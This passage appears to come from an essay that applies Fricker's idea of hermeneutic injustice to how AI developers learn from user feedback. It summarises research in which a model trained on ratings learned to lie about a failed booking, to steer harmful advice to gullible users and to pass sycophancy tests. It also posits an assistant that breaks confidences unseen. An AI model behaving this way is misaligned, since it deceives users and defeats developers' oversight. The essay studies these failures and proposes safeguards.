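Other philosophers doubt that Wood failed to understand her own experience. Clanchy notes that if she had, it would be hard to explain why she sought out a feminist group in particular. He focuses on the less controversial point that she couldn't make the official understand.

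Wood's reactions were visible. She had asked to move, fallen ill, resigned and appealed, but officials failed to interpret these reactions correctly. A record with the reason "personal" treats her the same as someone who resigned to live nearer to family. In the terms used for the assistant, φ(x) = φ(x′), and the distinction was missing both from the categories officials used to record reactions and from those they used to judge cases. Every woman in the discussion group could have left such a record without any official seeing a pattern.

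A system that learns from people's stated reasons would have had the same trouble. It might still have found an unexplained cluster, such as unusually many women citing personal reasons for leaving one laboratory. An investigator who asked the women to compare their experiences, as Farley's group did, would have been more likely to find the distinction than one who gave each woman a list of reasons to choose from.

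In other cases, a group has the concept and outsiders lack it. Fricker mentions the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who knows that a stranger is stalking him, but the police form has no box for it. She also discusses trans people, whose vocabulary was only beginning to spread beyond their communities when she wrote. Asking a wider range of people can work in such cases, because somebody can already describe the distinction.

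The omissions hardest to detect are those nobody reacts to. Suppose everyone in the family reads everyone else's letters, and none of them has thought to mind. They might object if they thought about it or had lived elsewhere for a while. Until then they produce no corrections, surprising reactions or disagreement, so no method that relies on people's behaviour can find the gap.

### Training on the signal

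A signal can also disappear because the system learns to suppress it. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to provoke as few objections as possible. It could learn to keep confidences, or to pass secrets only to relatives who never speak to the person who confided them. In a thousand disclosures it would still break a hundred confidences, but the people who had confided in it would not find out. If those hundred disclosures drew objections only at the 5% rate of other news, total objections would fall from 135 to 50, close to the 45 it would get by keeping every secret.

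In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of behaviour by repeatedly training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of travelling. A real traveller who believed the claim would discover the lie at the airport, long after giving the rating.

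In another task, the model talked to simulated users about problems such as drug use. Most of them rated it well for sound advice, but 2% were gullible and rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to identify the gullible users from their background and gave harmful advice mainly to them. This would be very hard to see in an A/B test, because in a trial with a thousand users, about 20 would receive the harmful advice, and they would be among the most satisfied.

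The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

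These were simulations with a small model and users designed to be exploitable, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. A much milder real example came six months later with the ChatGPT update, when OpenAI added user ratings to the reward and the model became more agreeable. Its flattery was conspicuous, and a model that flattered only the users who enjoyed it would probably have stayed in use longer.

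### What developers can do while nothing shows

Developers can widen the pool of evaluators. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it was exploring broader, "democratic" feedback on ChatGPT's default behavior. A wider pool helps most when some group already has the concept that everyone else lacks. But Fricker also describes how prejudice leads people to give some speakers less credit than they deserve, and adding evaluators won't help if the developer treats their objections as careless rating. Developers would do better to record a minority's objections separately and ask the objectors to explain them.

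An investigator can compensate for rarity by deliberately searching for unusual cases. If she can assemble a set of disclosures in which one in a hundred breaks a confidence, instead of one in a thousand, she needs about 1,200 disclosures instead of 57,000. She can't search for confidences until she has thought of them, but she can vary the circumstances around a message, such as who told whom, how they told them, who was absent and what happened afterwards, and hope that one of these is related to the missing distinction. She can also look at cases where people hesitated or gave a vague reason, such as "personal".

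Clanchy argues that people sometimes have an interest in staying unintelligible to others, and a developer who searches their conversations for unexplained distress may violate that interest.

A signal stays useful as a warning if the developer keeps it out of training, as OpenAI does with its search for worsening mood. But ratings are also useful for training, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer may therefore prefer to train on some kinds of reaction and reserve others for checking. Even a reserved signal becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions of a model, because a version that avoids provoking reactions will tend to be chosen even though nobody trained it to avoid them.

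Caution can limit the damage in the meantime. OpenAI has promised to block releases based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and to add an optional trial phase for some updates. Individual systems can be cautious too. The assistant can't tell which disclosures break a confidence, but it can tell that a sent message, unlike a draft, is permanent, so it could leave drafts for the user to approve until it has a long record with a particular family. The record needs to be long because even a thousand disclosures without a complaint are compatible with a complaint rate of about three in a thousand.

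Asking for approval takes up people's time, and after many drafts the user may approve everything without reading it. The approvals would then be weak evidence of whether the assistant is missing anything. The system can reduce this risk by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files, sending messages and publishing.

An assistant can also accept a refusal without asking for a reason. Clanchy suggests that a generous basic income would have spared Wood from explaining herself to an official. Similarly, a user who says "don't send that one" shouldn't have to supply the missing concept before the assistant complies.
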